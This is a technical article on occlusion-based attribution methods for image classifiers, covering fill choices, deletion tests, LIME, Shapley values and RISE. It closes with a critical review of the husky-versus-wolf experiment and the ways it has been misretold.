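Filling the hidden pixels with the average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel caused much the same bias in the ResNet as black did. Blur reduced the bias but didn't remove it. It also didn't hide everything, since Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell by eye what was in some fully blurred photographs. Agarwal and Nguyen had found a similar bias with grey superpixels. Of 100,000 altered images, about 20.5% got the label "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom).

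These experiments scatter many filled patches over an image, while an ordinary occlusion map hides one region at a time with a sliding square, so its bias is probably smaller. Jain and colleagues did find the bias weaker with very large patches. In an experiment closer to the sliding test, they removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether two networks that list the objects present still listed the same other objects. The list changed more for the ResNet than for the transformer. That fits missingness bias, but the ResNet may also have relied more on people to recognize other objects, which would be a real dependence.

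Dropping tokens is only part of the reason the transformer did better. When Jain and colleagues painted the patches black for the transformer too, it still did much better than the ResNet, though not as well as with dropped tokens. A transformer that always saw 196 tokens in training might also behave differently when given fewer, so they trained another with half the tokens missing. It behaved almost the same as the original.

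Dropping tokens is a good option for transformers, but the mask must follow the patch boundaries, and the tester must be able to change the forward pass, which someone who can only submit images cannot do.

### Deletion tests and retraining

*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes a common way to grade an attribution map, called a deletion test or pixel flipping. The tester replaces the pixels with a fill, starting with those that score highest on the map, and records the output after each step. A smaller area under the resulting curve counts as better because the output fell sooner. An insertion test starts from a fully filled or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a faster rise in the output counts as better.

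Unlike a check against a box around the object, a deletion test can reward a map for exposing a shortcut. With a neutral fill, the invented snow classifier's probability averages 0.30 over the four steps of the test if the snow is deleted first and the animal last, and 0.50 if the animal is deleted first. A lower average is better, so the map that ranks the snow highest correctly gets the better score.

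A deletion test is a series of occlusions, so the fill affects the grade as well as the map. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included maps of random noise in such a comparison to expose the problem, and it attributes the fall in output both to the lost information and to the unnatural look of isolated filled pixels. Jain and colleagues found that this second effect can mask the first. They graded four sets of LIME maps on the ResNet: its own, those of a copy trained from a different random seed, those of the transformer, and random ones. With black fills, deleting pixels according to any of the four sets changed the ResNet's answers at about the same rate, so the test didn't distinguish the ResNet's own maps from random ones. On the transformer with dropped tokens, the transformer's own maps scored clearly best.

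The grey sliding square did poorly in Agarwal and Nguyen's deletion tests, which replaced deleted pixels with zeros. On ImageNet, its maps scored 0.200 against 0.208 for random maps, where lower is better. On Places365, a collection of scenes, they did worse than random maps, scoring 0.256 against 0.215. Making the maps with generated fills instead improved the scores to 0.177 on ImageNet and 0.194 on Places365. It isn't clear how much the poor scores reflect flaws in the maps rather than in the test.

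A better fill in the test helps, but it can favour maps made with the same fill. Chang and colleagues graded their maps with their own inpainter and acknowledge that this may have favoured the maps made with it. But maps made with other generative fills also beat those made with average colour, blur and noise in the same test.

Another approach is to train the classifier on images with pixels already blacked out, so that such images are no longer out of distribution. According to Jain and colleagues, Hooker and colleagues argued that a removal test needs new models trained this way. Jain and colleagues tried a version of this by blacking out a random half of the patches while training a ResNet. Its predictions became much more stable, and the deletion test could now be used to distinguish the ResNet's maps from random ones.

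Hooker and colleagues themselves raised the objection that the retrained model is a different model, which may not depend on the same features as the original. Training it also takes a lot of computation. The difference between the models is a severe problem when testing for a shortcut. If a tester blacked out the snow in every wolf photograph and retrained, the new classifier could rely on the animal or learn that a black area means "wolf", but neither outcome would establish what the original classifier used.

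### A light fill over snow

Suppose the husky-versus-wolf classifier, which Ribeiro and colleagues made bad on purpose, labels any picture with a light area at the bottom "wolf". We can only infer from that rule how a sliding square would affect the classifier, because they used LIME and didn't run the sliding test.

A white square over the snow would leave the area light, so the probability of "wolf" would barely change and the map would miss the shortcut. Blurring the snow or filling the region with its own average colour would do little better, because the result would still look much like snow. Samples from the surroundings or generated content could put the snow back. Average ImageNet grey is a little under half of full brightness, so its effect would depend on how light an area must be before the classifier treats it as snow. A black square would remove the light area, but it would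 add a dark shape that might have effects of its own.

The opposite error could occur in a photograph of a husky on grass. A white square covering some of the grass might look like snow and lower the probability of "husky". The map would then mark the grass as strong evidence for "husky", even if the classifier had learned nothing about grass.

A light fill could also reverse the result of the deletion test. If the invented classifier counts a white tile as snow, deleting the snow first gives an average probability of 0.959, and deleting the animal first gives 0.953. The map that ranks the animal highest then scores slightly better, although the classifier depends almost entirely on snow.

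The simplest precaution is to run the test at least twice, with a dark fill and a light one. If the score for the bottom of the picture is large with black and close to zero with white, the classifier is probably responding to brightness there. Putting the same fills on photographs without snow also helps, because a rise in the "wolf" output under the white square can't come from hiding snow.

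## Hiding several regions at once, and how LIME works

The main failure of tests that hide one region at a time occurs when an image contains the same evidence twice, whatever fill is used for the hidden region. If either of two patches of snow is enough to make a classifier label the image "wolf", hiding one doesn't change the output because the other is still visible, so a sliding square gives both patches a score of zero. The usual remedy is to hide several regions at once, in many combinations. LIME does this, as do two other attribution methods, Shapley values and RISE.

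### When any patch of snow is enough

The invented snow classifier had three tiles of snow and one region containing the animal, and each visible tile added 2 to the wolf logit. Suppose that a single visible tile now adds 6 and further tiles add nothing:

$$z = -3 + 6\max(s_1, s_2, s_3) + 0.2a$$

As before, 1 means visible and 0 means hidden, so the maximum is 1 as long as at least one snow tile is visible.

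| Hidden | Calculation | Logit | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 + 6 + 0.2 | 3.2 | |
| The animal | −3 + 6 + 0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| One snow tile | −3 + 6 + 0.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Two snow tiles | −3 + 6 + 0.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| All three snow tiles | −3 + 0 + 0.2 | −2.8 | 6.0 |

Hiding all the snow lowers the logit by 6, thirty times as much as hiding the animal, and changes the label to "husky". But a mask the size of one tile gives every snow tile a score of 0 and the animal a score of 0.2. The map therefore highlights only the animal, and a tester looking for a shortcut would conclude that there wasn't one.

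Hiding the tiles in pairs doesn't reveal the problem either. Hiding all the snow would, but snow often lies on both sides of an animal, and a square mask that covers both sides covers the animal too.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe how removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to correlated features that matter a lot together. They sort 26 explanation methods by how each method removes features, which output it measures, and how it summarizes each feature's influence. For an occlusion test, the first choice is the fill and the second is between outputs such as the logit and the probability. Occlusion can miss redundant snow because of the third choice, since it scores each region with one subtraction while the rest of the image is visible. Other summaries can find the snow with the same fill and output.

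### Two ways to average over sixteen images

Four regions can be visible or hidden in $2^4 = 16$ combinations. One way to summarize all sixteen is to approximate the logit with a weighted sum,

$$\hat{z} = w_0 + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3 + w_4 a,$$

and choose the weights that make the total squared error as small as possible. Because the sixteen images include every combination exactly once, the best weight for a region is just the average logit when it is visible minus the average logit when it is hidden.

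The snow contributes 6 in all eight images where the first snow tile is visible. Of the eight where it is hidden, six still show another snow tile and two show none, so the snow contributes $6 \times 6/8 = 4.5$ on average. The animal appears in half of each group, so its contribution cancels out. The tile's weight is $6 - 4.5 = 1.5$. The other two snow tiles get the same weight, and the animal gets 0.2.

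The weights now point clearly to the snow. But the weighted sum is a poor description of the classifier, as its predictions for the images with a visible animal show:

| Snow tiles visible | Actual logit | Fitted logit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 0 | −2.8 | 0.2 |

The real logit stays level until the last tile is hidden, then drops sharply, while the fitted logit falls by the same amount with each tile hidden. Over all sixteen images, the fit accounts for 43% of the variation in the logit.

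The Shapley value is a different average, taken from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players according to what each contributes. Here the players are regions. We start with every region hidden, reveal them one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in the logit when it appears. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the redundant example, the first snow tile to appear gets a credit of 6 and the other two get 0. Each tile is the first of the three in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is $6/3 = 2$. The animal adds 0.2 whenever it appears, so its Shapley value is 0.2.

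The formula that Covert and colleagues give groups the orders by which regions are already visible:

$$\text{Sh}_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \big)$$

$D$ is the set of all $d$ regions, $S$ is a set of regions that doesn't include region $i$, and $u(S)$ is the output when only the regions in $S$ are visible. A snow tile makes a difference only if no other snow is visible, so $S$ must be either empty, with weight $1/4$, or the animal alone, with weight $1/4 \times 1/3 = 1/12$. The weights add up to $1/3$, and $1/3 \times 6 = 2$.

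Shapley values always add up to the output with everything visible minus the output with everything hidden. Here that difference is $3.2 - (-3) = 6.2$, which equals $3 \times 2 + 0.2$. The weights from the linear fit add up to only 4.7. They are Banzhaf values, also from game theory, which give every set $S$ equal weight and so need not add up to this difference.

Shapley values still depend on the choice of fill, because computing $u(S)$ requires putting something in place of the hidden regions. Sarpong and Commey point out that a fixed fill and an average over likely contents give the same Shapley values only when features are independent, and neighbouring parts of a photograph almost never are. The number of combinations also doubles with each extra region, so testers have to estimate Shapley values from a sample of the combinations.

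### How LIME explains an image

LIME also fits a weighted sum, but to a random sample of combinations. Its name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it on the husky-versus-wolf classifier that they had made bad on purpose. For an image $x$ and one class, their procedure is:

1. Divide the image into $d$ superpixels with a standard segmentation algorithm.
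2. Draw a random list $m$ of $d$ ones and zeros, one for each superpixel.
3. Make an altered image $x_m$ by turning every superpixel with a zero grey.
4. Run the classifier on $x_m$ and record the probability of the class, $f(x_m)$.
5. Give $x_m$ a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for many random lists.
7. Use a method called Lasso to choose the $K$ superpixels that best predict the recorded probabilities.
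8. Fit a weight for each of those $K$ superpixels, and highlight the ones with positive weights.

The weight in step 5 is called the proximity kernel:

$$\pi(m) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, x_m)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$D$ is a distance between the original and the altered image, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. An unaltered image has a distance of zero and a weight of 1. At a distance of one kernel width the weight is 0.37, and at two it is 0.018. A complicated classifier may behave simply near one particular image, so the fit should mostly reflect altered images that resemble it, which is what "local" means in LIME's name.

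The fit minimizes the weighted squared loss

$$\sum_m \pi(m) \Big( f(x_m) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j m_j \Big)^2$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible. The limit of $K$ superpixels keeps the explanation short enough for a person to read. Ribeiro and colleagues set $K$ to 10 for their example with the Inception network. Finding the best $K$ superpixels exactly would take too long, which is why they use Lasso. It minimizes the same kind of loss plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and the penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. As the penalty is relaxed, more superpixels get a nonzero weight, until there are $K$ of them. Step 8 then fits those $K$ again without the penalty, which would otherwise make their weights too small.

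The LIME package for images doesn't always follow the original LIME paper. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) describe the package's defaults in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*. It finds superpixels with quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. It hides each superpixel with probability one half, whereas the LIME paper first draws the number of visible superpixels at random. Instead of Lasso, it uses ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights and so shrinks them without setting any to zero. The user then usually displays the five superpixels with the largest positive weights, but the display doesn't show how large those weights are.

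The default fill is a bigger concern for snow, because the package replaces a hidden superpixel with its own average colour, which barely changes a smooth patch of snow. The grey fill in the original paper would change it much more.

### LIME and the sliding square compared

LIME and the sliding square share a lot. Both need only the classifier's output, both explain one class for one image, and both measure the effect of a fill along with the effect of losing the region. They differ in which regions they hide and in what they do with the results:

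| | Sliding square | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | Identical squares, which may overlap | Superpixels of varying shape, which don't overlap |
| Hidden in each image | One region | A random set of regions |
| Score for a region | The drop in output when it alone is hidden | Its weight in a linear fit to all the altered images |
| Repeated runs | Give the same map | Give the same map only with the same random seed |

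For a classifier that is a plain weighted sum of pixels, the last two differences don't matter. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's weight for a superpixel then settles on

$$\sum_{u} \lambda_u (x_u - r_u),$$

where the sum runs over the pixels in the superpixel, $\lambda_u$ is the classifier's weight for pixel $u$, $x_u$ is the pixel's value and $r_u$ is its replacement. That is exactly the drop in output from hiding the superpixel alone. So if LIME and an occlusion test use the same regions, fill and output but give clearly different scores, either the classifier isn't a plain sum or LIME's sample was too small.

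Hiding many regions at once moves the altered images further out of distribution. With 60 superpixels, the package's coin flips nearly always hide between 22 and 38. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that the difference between an ImageNet photograph and LIME's altered versions was typically about 0.7 times the size of the photograph, both measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel values. Blacking out half of the pixels would produce about the same difference. Jain and colleagues found strong missingness bias in a ResNet at that level, so the bias is probably a bigger problem for LIME than for a single sliding square.

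### The kernel width decides what LIME measures

A narrow kernel gives nearly all the weight to images with very little hidden, which brings back the problem with redundant snow. Covert and colleagues show that a linear fit using only images with at most one hidden region gives exactly the scores of the one-region test. Weighting all combinations equally gives Banzhaf values. A third set of weights gives Shapley values, by forcing the fit to match the classifier's output exactly on the original image and the fully hidden one.

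Applied to the redundant snow classifier, with no penalty on the weights, the choice of kernel gives:

| How the fit weights the 16 combinations | Each snow tile | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only those with at most one region hidden | 0 | 0.2 |
| Kernel based on the number of hidden regions, width 0.25 | Less than $10^{-12}$ | 0.2 |
| Kernel based on cosine distance, width 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
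| Counts all equally | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Uses the Shapley weights | 2 | 0.2 |

The second and third rows both use a width of 0.25 because published accounts of LIME disagree about the formula. Tan and colleagues take $D^2$ to be the number of hidden superpixels. With 20 superpixels, an image with one hidden then has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and an image with half of them hidden has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Garreau and Mardaoui give the package's default as

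$$\pi(m) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1 - \sqrt{1 - h})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $h$ is the fraction of superpixels hidden and $\nu$ is the width. This comes from the cosine distance between $m$ and a list of all ones. With half the superpixels hidden, the weight is 0.50.

A LIME result is therefore hard to interpret if its author gives the kernel width but not the formula. With the first formula, LIME is almost a one-region test and misses the redundant snow. With the second, it detects the snow, but each tile gets only about a quarter of the weight it would have if all combinations counted equally.

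### Random draws and segmentation

Tan and colleagues measured how much LIME's explanations depend on the random seed. They explained the same photograph twice with different seeds, using 16,384 altered images each time, and compared the two resulting sets of superpixels with the Jaccard index, which is the number in both sets divided by the number in either. The index was below 0.4, which for sets of five superpixels would mean at most two in common.

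They attribute the instability to the tiny weights that their formula produces. With 20 superpixels, only about 2 in 100,000 random draws hide fewer than two, so the sample contains almost none of the images that carry most of the weight. The penalty in the ridge regression then dominates and pushes every coefficient towards zero. They propose building the kernel into the sampling by hiding each superpixel with a probability that depends on $\sigma$ and weighting the resulting images equally. In theory this gives the same answer as LIME with far fewer samples. It needs a kernel wider than 0.25, however, because at that width the probability of hiding a given superpixel is about 1 in 9 million, and nearly every sampled image would be the untouched original.

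Tiny weights can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a tester fits a weighted sum to the redundant snow classifier's outputs on 100 random combinations, all counted equally and with no penalty. Each region's weight then varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the animal's weight, which should be 0.2, comes out negative in about a quarter of the draws. This variation comes from the part of the classifier's behaviour that a weighted sum can't describe. A weighted sum describes the earlier additive snow classifier perfectly, so any reasonable sample gives exactly 2 for each tile and 0.2 for the animal.

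Limiting an explanation to a fixed number of superpixels, $K$, can make small variations look large. If $K$ is 2 in the redundant example, the explanation can include only two of the three equally important snow tiles, and which one it leaves out is random.

Bansal and colleagues also found that LIME's maps often changed with the random seed and the number of altered images. Their two classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes didn't consistently give more stable LIME maps. They suggest that such training protects against changes to individual pixels but not to whole superpixels.

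van Busschbach (2023), in *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, saw a milder version in a student reproduction of the husky-versus-wolf experiment. Different seeds highlighted slightly different superpixels in roughly the same area, and so did changing the fill from grey to black. This is weak evidence about LIME itself, because the reproduction appears to give more weight to altered images the further they are from the original, which is the reverse of what LIME does.

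Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's weights settle on fixed values as the sample grows, though they describe the guarantee as quite poor when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow. The required sample size grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with $e^{4/\nu^2}$. This exponential factor is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at the default width. That is a worst case, and for simple invented classifiers they got close to the predicted weights with an ordinary sample. A practical check is to run LIME with several seeds and see which superpixels keep appearing.

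Stable weights can still depend on how the image was divided. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this with a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a particular shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1. If the segmentation splits the shape among $p$ superpixels, the detector is unchanged, but each of them gets a weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$ when the kernel is wide, which is a half for two superpixels and a sixteenth for five. Even a sliver of the shape in a second superpixel halves the weight of the first.

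*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that automatic segmentation works badly on noisy images and partly covered objects, including in medical images. Its method lets the user outline a region by hand before the software divides the image. This could help someone test whether a classifier relies on a chest drain, but only if they already suspect the drain.

Some cues don't fit into any superpixel. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole photograph, so no set of visible and hidden superpixels can explain the label. A missing cue causes a similar problem. In van Busschbach's reproduction, every superpixel in a photograph of a husky without snow got a weight of zero, because greying out parts of it never added the white area that would have changed the label to "wolf".

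### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid segmentation because, they argue, superpixels may not match the regions a classifier uses. Their method generates a small random grid of ones and zeros, enlarges it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crops it at a random offset. This produces a soft-edged mask that dims some parts of the image towards black and leaves others visible. They don't mask pixels independently because small scattered changes can have odd effects on a classifier and the number of possible masks would be enormous.

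A pixel's score is the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

$M$ is the random mask, $\lambda$ is the pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel. In practice, Petsiuk and colleagues multiply each mask by the output it produced, add up the results, and divide by the number of masks and by the average mask value. A ResNet-50 also predicted "cow" for a photograph of several sheep, and the map for "cow" marked the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the network may have seen few black sheep in training.

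RISE also finds redundant snow, but only the differences between its scores are meaningful. Suppose each region of the image is visible half the time and the snow classifier outputs the probability of "wolf". A snow tile then scores 0.957 and the animal 0.848, but a region with no effect would score 0.844, because some snow is visible in most of the images. A score well above zero doesn't show that the region matters because RISE, as Covert and colleagues note, leaves out the outputs from images in which the region is hidden. A Banzhaf value subtracts the average of those outputs.

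RISE also shares some of the other methods' limits. Its grid size affects the map much as the mask size affects an occlusion map, its scores vary with the random draw of masks, and it always fills hidden areas with black.

### What one number per region leaves out

Every method so far gives each region one number, which can't fully describe how regions work together. For example, three versions of the snow classifier all give a logit of 3.2 for the full image and −2.8 when all the snow is hidden. In the first, any one visible snow tile is enough to give 3.2. In the second, each visible tile adds 2. In the third, the snow counts only if all three tiles are visible, so its contribution is $6\min(s_1, s_2, s_3)$.

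| Rule for the snow | Tile hidden alone | Equal-weight linear fit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tile is enough | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Each tile adds 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All tiles are needed | 6 | 1.5 | 2 |

The Shapley values are identical, although removing one tile affects the classifiers very differently. The linear fit gives the first and third rules the same weights, even though those rules are opposites. The one-region test distinguishes all three rules, but adding up its tile scores gives the snow a total importance of anywhere from 0 to 18.

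Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the classifier is strongly nonlinear near the image. They suggest measuring how well the linear fit predicts the recorded outputs and showing the result to the user. In the example, the fit accounts for all the variation in the logit under the second rule but only 43% under the other two. The figure was close to zero for the photograph that Tan and colleagues used to show LIME's instability. A low figure is a good reason not to trust the weights, but you can't tell from it which regions interact or how.

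A tester who already suspects the snow can check it more directly by hiding each patch of snow alone and then hiding all of them together. If hiding them together lowers the score by much more than the separate drops added up, the classifier can probably use one patch in place of another. If the joint drop is much smaller than that sum, the classifier probably needs several patches at once. Logits are best for this comparison, because the flat part of the sigmoid can make the patches look redundant even in the purely additive classifier.

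## The husky-versus-wolf experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately put the snow into their training images, unlike the chest drains and hospital differences in the X-ray studies, which got in by accident. They wanted to test whether LIME's explanations help people notice a shortcut, so they needed a classifier with a fault they already knew about.

### Twenty photographs

Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They used them to train a logistic regression, which puts this weighted sum through the sigmoid to get the probability of "wolf":

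$$z = b + \sum_j w_j h_j(x)$$

Ribeiro and colleagues computed the inputs $h_j(x)$ by running each photograph $x$ through the beginning of Inception, an image classifier that Google had already trained, and taking the output of its first max-pooling layer. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood of a feature map. Because this layer comes early in the network, its outputs mostly represent edges and colours at particular places in the picture. Only the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ were fitted to the 20 photographs.

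In the original version of Inception, which the paper cites, that layer outputs 64 numbers at each of 56 by 56 positions, or 200,704 per photograph. That is about 10,000 times the number of training photographs, so there are countless ways to separate the wolves from the huskies perfectly. Snow was probably the easiest difference to learn, because a large pale area changes many of the numbers in the same way in every wolf photograph. Numbers from such an early layer also don't describe anything as large as a wolf's face.

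Ribeiro and colleagues then ran the classifier on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

This rule is their summary of the 60 predictions. They don't say how many of the photographs showed a wolf without snow or a husky with snow, which are the only ones that can show whether the classifier detects snow or wolves. They also don't give the classifier's accuracy, which would depend mostly on the same numbers. Even if the rule held for all 60 photographs, the classifier could break it in up to about 5% of similar ones (at 95% confidence). But LIME's explanations provide separate evidence, because LIME alters the picture and records what the classifier does. The explanation printed in the paper is for a husky on snow that the classifier called a wolf, and it highlights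 the snow.

### The test on 27 students

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues chose them because the task requires some familiarity with spurious correlations and generalization.

Each student first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. The set was balanced, which presumably means five wolves and five huskies:

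| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 4, all labelled "wolf" | 1, labelled "husky" |
| Huskies | 1, labelled "wolf" | 4, all labelled "husky" |

Eight predictions were right and two were wrong. The students answered questions about whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and judged whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the classifier might be using.

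| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

Of the 15 students who hadn't mentioned the snow at first, at least 13 did so after seeing the explanations. By then, 25 of the 27 students mentioned the snow and 3 trusted the classifier, so at least one did both. Such a student may have understood the explanation but thought the classifier would do well enough because wolves usually do appear on snow.

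Ribeiro and colleagues also report that the students became much more certain that snow was the determining factor. They give no measurement of this certainty, and it can't be inferred from the count in the table, because a student who listed snow among several guesses counts the same as one who was sure of it.

### What else could have changed the answers

The experiment had no control group. Every student saw the photographs first without explanations and then with them, so the effect of the explanations is mixed with the effect of a second look. By then the students had already thought about how the classifier worked, and some might have spotted the snow without help. Showing people new information and asking again whether they trust the classifier may also suggest that their answer should change. A second group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations would have shown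 how much of the change came from these causes.

The drop in trust is also hard to interpret because the students judged only one classifier, and it was a bad one. Explanations that made people suspicious of every classifier would have produced the same result. To rule this out, Ribeiro and colleagues would have needed to test whether the students kept trusting a good classifier.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. If explanations had no effect, and a student who changed an answer was equally likely to change it in either direction, the chance of a shift at least as large as the one in mentions of snow would be between 0.0002 and 0.0024. For trust, it would be between 0.016 and 0.092. (These are ranges because the paper gives only totals, not how many students changed their answers each way.) So the rise in mentions of snow is very unlikely to be due to chance, while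 the drop in trust could be. The experiment also had no control group, and these calculations don't rule out that a second look alone could shift answers in one direction.

The two errors made the shortcut easier to see. The presence or absence of snow matches all ten predictions, while the actual animal matches only eight, so an attentive student could work out the rule from the photographs alone. An ordinary held-out sample would rarely make the shortcut this easy to see. If snow matched the label in 95% of photographs, a random sample of ten would contain no exceptions about 60% of the time, and two or more only about 9% of the time.

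This probably didn't exaggerate the benefit of the explanations, though. Students had already seen the errors in the first round, which may be why 12 of them suspected the snow before seeing any explanation. That left less for the explanations to add. If students had seen no errors, fewer would probably have guessed the snow at first, and the explanations might have made a bigger difference. They might also have made a smaller one, because highlighted snow is easier to excuse behind a correctly labelled wolf than behind a misclassified husky.

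The explanations probably caused most of the rise in mentions of snow. Fewer than half of the students had mentioned it after a first look, and a second look alone would probably not have led nearly all the others to do so. But the students may have had very little to work out, since the explanations highlighted snow, they were asked what the classifier used, and "snow" counted as the correct answer. The result supports the claim that people with some training can read a correct explanation when the cue is large and easy to name. It doesn't show that they would have noticed a wrong explanation or recognized a subtler cue.

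Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, have a similar reservation. They point out that the classifier had only two classes and an obvious bias, and they consider it unclear whether the result would apply to a convolutional network with many classes. They then ran a study in which people who saw saliency maps and people who didn't were in separate groups.

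### How the experiment gets retold

The most common mistake is to present the shortcut as an accident. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019), a medical review, does this under a heading that begins "Accidentally fitting confounders". According to the review, the model learned that wolves usually stand on snow and dogs on grass. The review cites Ribeiro and colleagues but doesn't mention that they chose the photographs to produce this result. It then lists real accidents, such as a skin cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. A reader would reasonably assume that the wolf result was an accident too.

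*Ground truth based comparison of saliency maps algorithms* (2023) describes the experiment as a famous illustration of an "insufficient learning base". More variety in the photographs would have helped, but a larger number alone would not, since 20,000 photographs chosen by the same rule would have taught the same shortcut as 20.

Part of the confusion may come from how the researchers themselves told the story. Singh's slides for a talk, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, first present the classifier as a tool for deciding whether to adopt a dog. One slide reads "Only 1 mistake!", and a later one reads "we've built a great snow detector". The text of the slides doesn't mention that the photographs were hand-picked or why, though Singh may have explained both aloud.

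A report on one of Singh's talks, published by the University of California, Irvine (UCI), where he worked, reads like the story of a discovery. According to UCI, one of his students made a classifier in a few hours that "seemed to work—at first" but turned out to be recognizing snow. *Training computers to think more like scientists*, from the University of California, San Francisco, goes further by asking readers to imagine that they wrote such a program and noticed the snow only after repeated testing. For more on the example, it refers them to an article called *Husky or Wolf?*, apparently UCI's report.

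*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* corrects another version of the husky story, from HackerNoon's *Dogs, wolves, data science, and why machines must learn like humans do* (2017), in which "one neural network" simply learns the wrong thing. The correction quotes Ribeiro and colleagues' statement that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* is mainly about an older story, in which a military neural network learned to recognize the weather or the time of day instead of tanks, and it concludes that this probably never happened. The husky experiment did take place, but the retellings are wrong about how the classifier came to be faulty.

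Because the researchers planted the snow shortcut deliberately, the experiment is not evidence that classifiers pick up shortcuts in ordinary use, how common such shortcuts are, or that LIME can expose one nobody knew about. The X-ray studies are much better examples of shortcuts learned in ordinary use. But planting the fault had an important advantage, because the evaluators knew the correct answer when they judged what the students wrote.

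Another mistake is about the kind of model. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) write in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* that "the trained network" used snow to tell the classes apart. They don't give the size of the training set, and because the paper is a survey of convolutional networks, most readers will picture a deep network trained on a large collection of photographs. Google had trained Inception that way, but the part that learned to use snow was a logistic regression trained on 20 examples.

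The wording has a basis in the original paper, where Ribeiro and colleagues write that the students speculated about what "the neural network" was picking up on. One of Singh's slides introduces the example as "Neural Network Explanations", and even *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* calls the classifier a neural network while correcting the other error. The name is partly right, since the first layers of a network supplied the classifier's inputs. But the experiment can't show that a whole deep network trained on a large and varied set of images would also rely on snow.

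Alqaraawi and colleagues correctly describe the bias as deliberate, but they say the students first saw "ten incorrect predictions", when eight of the ten were correct. This error affects how readers interpret the students' trust. It would be very strange for 10 of 27 graduate students to trust a classifier that had just been wrong ten times in a row, but a sensible person could mistakenly trust one that had been right eight times out of ten.

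The participants' expertise has also been overstated. In slides for a November 2016 talk, Ribeiro and colleagues showed the results under the title "Did ML experts notice it?", although participants had needed only one graduate course to qualify.

Some retellings are mostly right. *Deep learning for studying drawing behavior* (2023) calls the experiment "purposely bad-designed" and correctly describes the difference in backgrounds. It also says the model worked well judged by accuracy alone, but the only accuracy that can be calculated from Ribeiro and colleagues' paper is 80%, on the ten photographs they selected for the students.

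### A student reimplementation at Utrecht

van Busschbach rebuilt the classifier and the LIME explanations for a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University in 2023. The thesis covers only the technical half of the experiment and includes no test on people. It also had to start from new photographs, because the original paper doesn't include the training set or the settings for the models.

van Busschbach collected 15 photographs of wolves and 15 of huskies from Google Images, again with snow in the lower half of every wolf picture and of no husky picture. Ten of each went into the training set and five of each into the test set. The classifier was again a logistic regression, but it took the raw colour values of pictures shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, which makes 49,152 inputs. The thesis describes the original inputs as coming from Inception's first "soft-max layer", when they came from its first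 max-pooling layer.

The classifier got seven of the ten test photographs right, calling two huskies wolves and one wolf a husky. Random guessing would do at least this well about 17% of the time, so the score is weak evidence that the classifier had learned anything general. The errors also show that it didn't sort the photographs strictly by the presence of snow, which would have got all ten right because the test photographs had the same bias as the training photographs. Van Busschbach notes that the misclassified wolf had only a small white area at the bottom, and suggests that the misclassified huskies may have had white areas in the wrong places.

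The thesis shows LIME explanations for three photographs, each made from 5,000 altered images with the hidden superpixels in grey:

| Photograph | Prediction | What the explanation highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | Wolf | Snow in the lower half, and the wolf's brown leg |
| Husky without snow | Husky | Nothing |
| Husky on snow | Wolf | Snow in the lower half, and a white area at the upper left |

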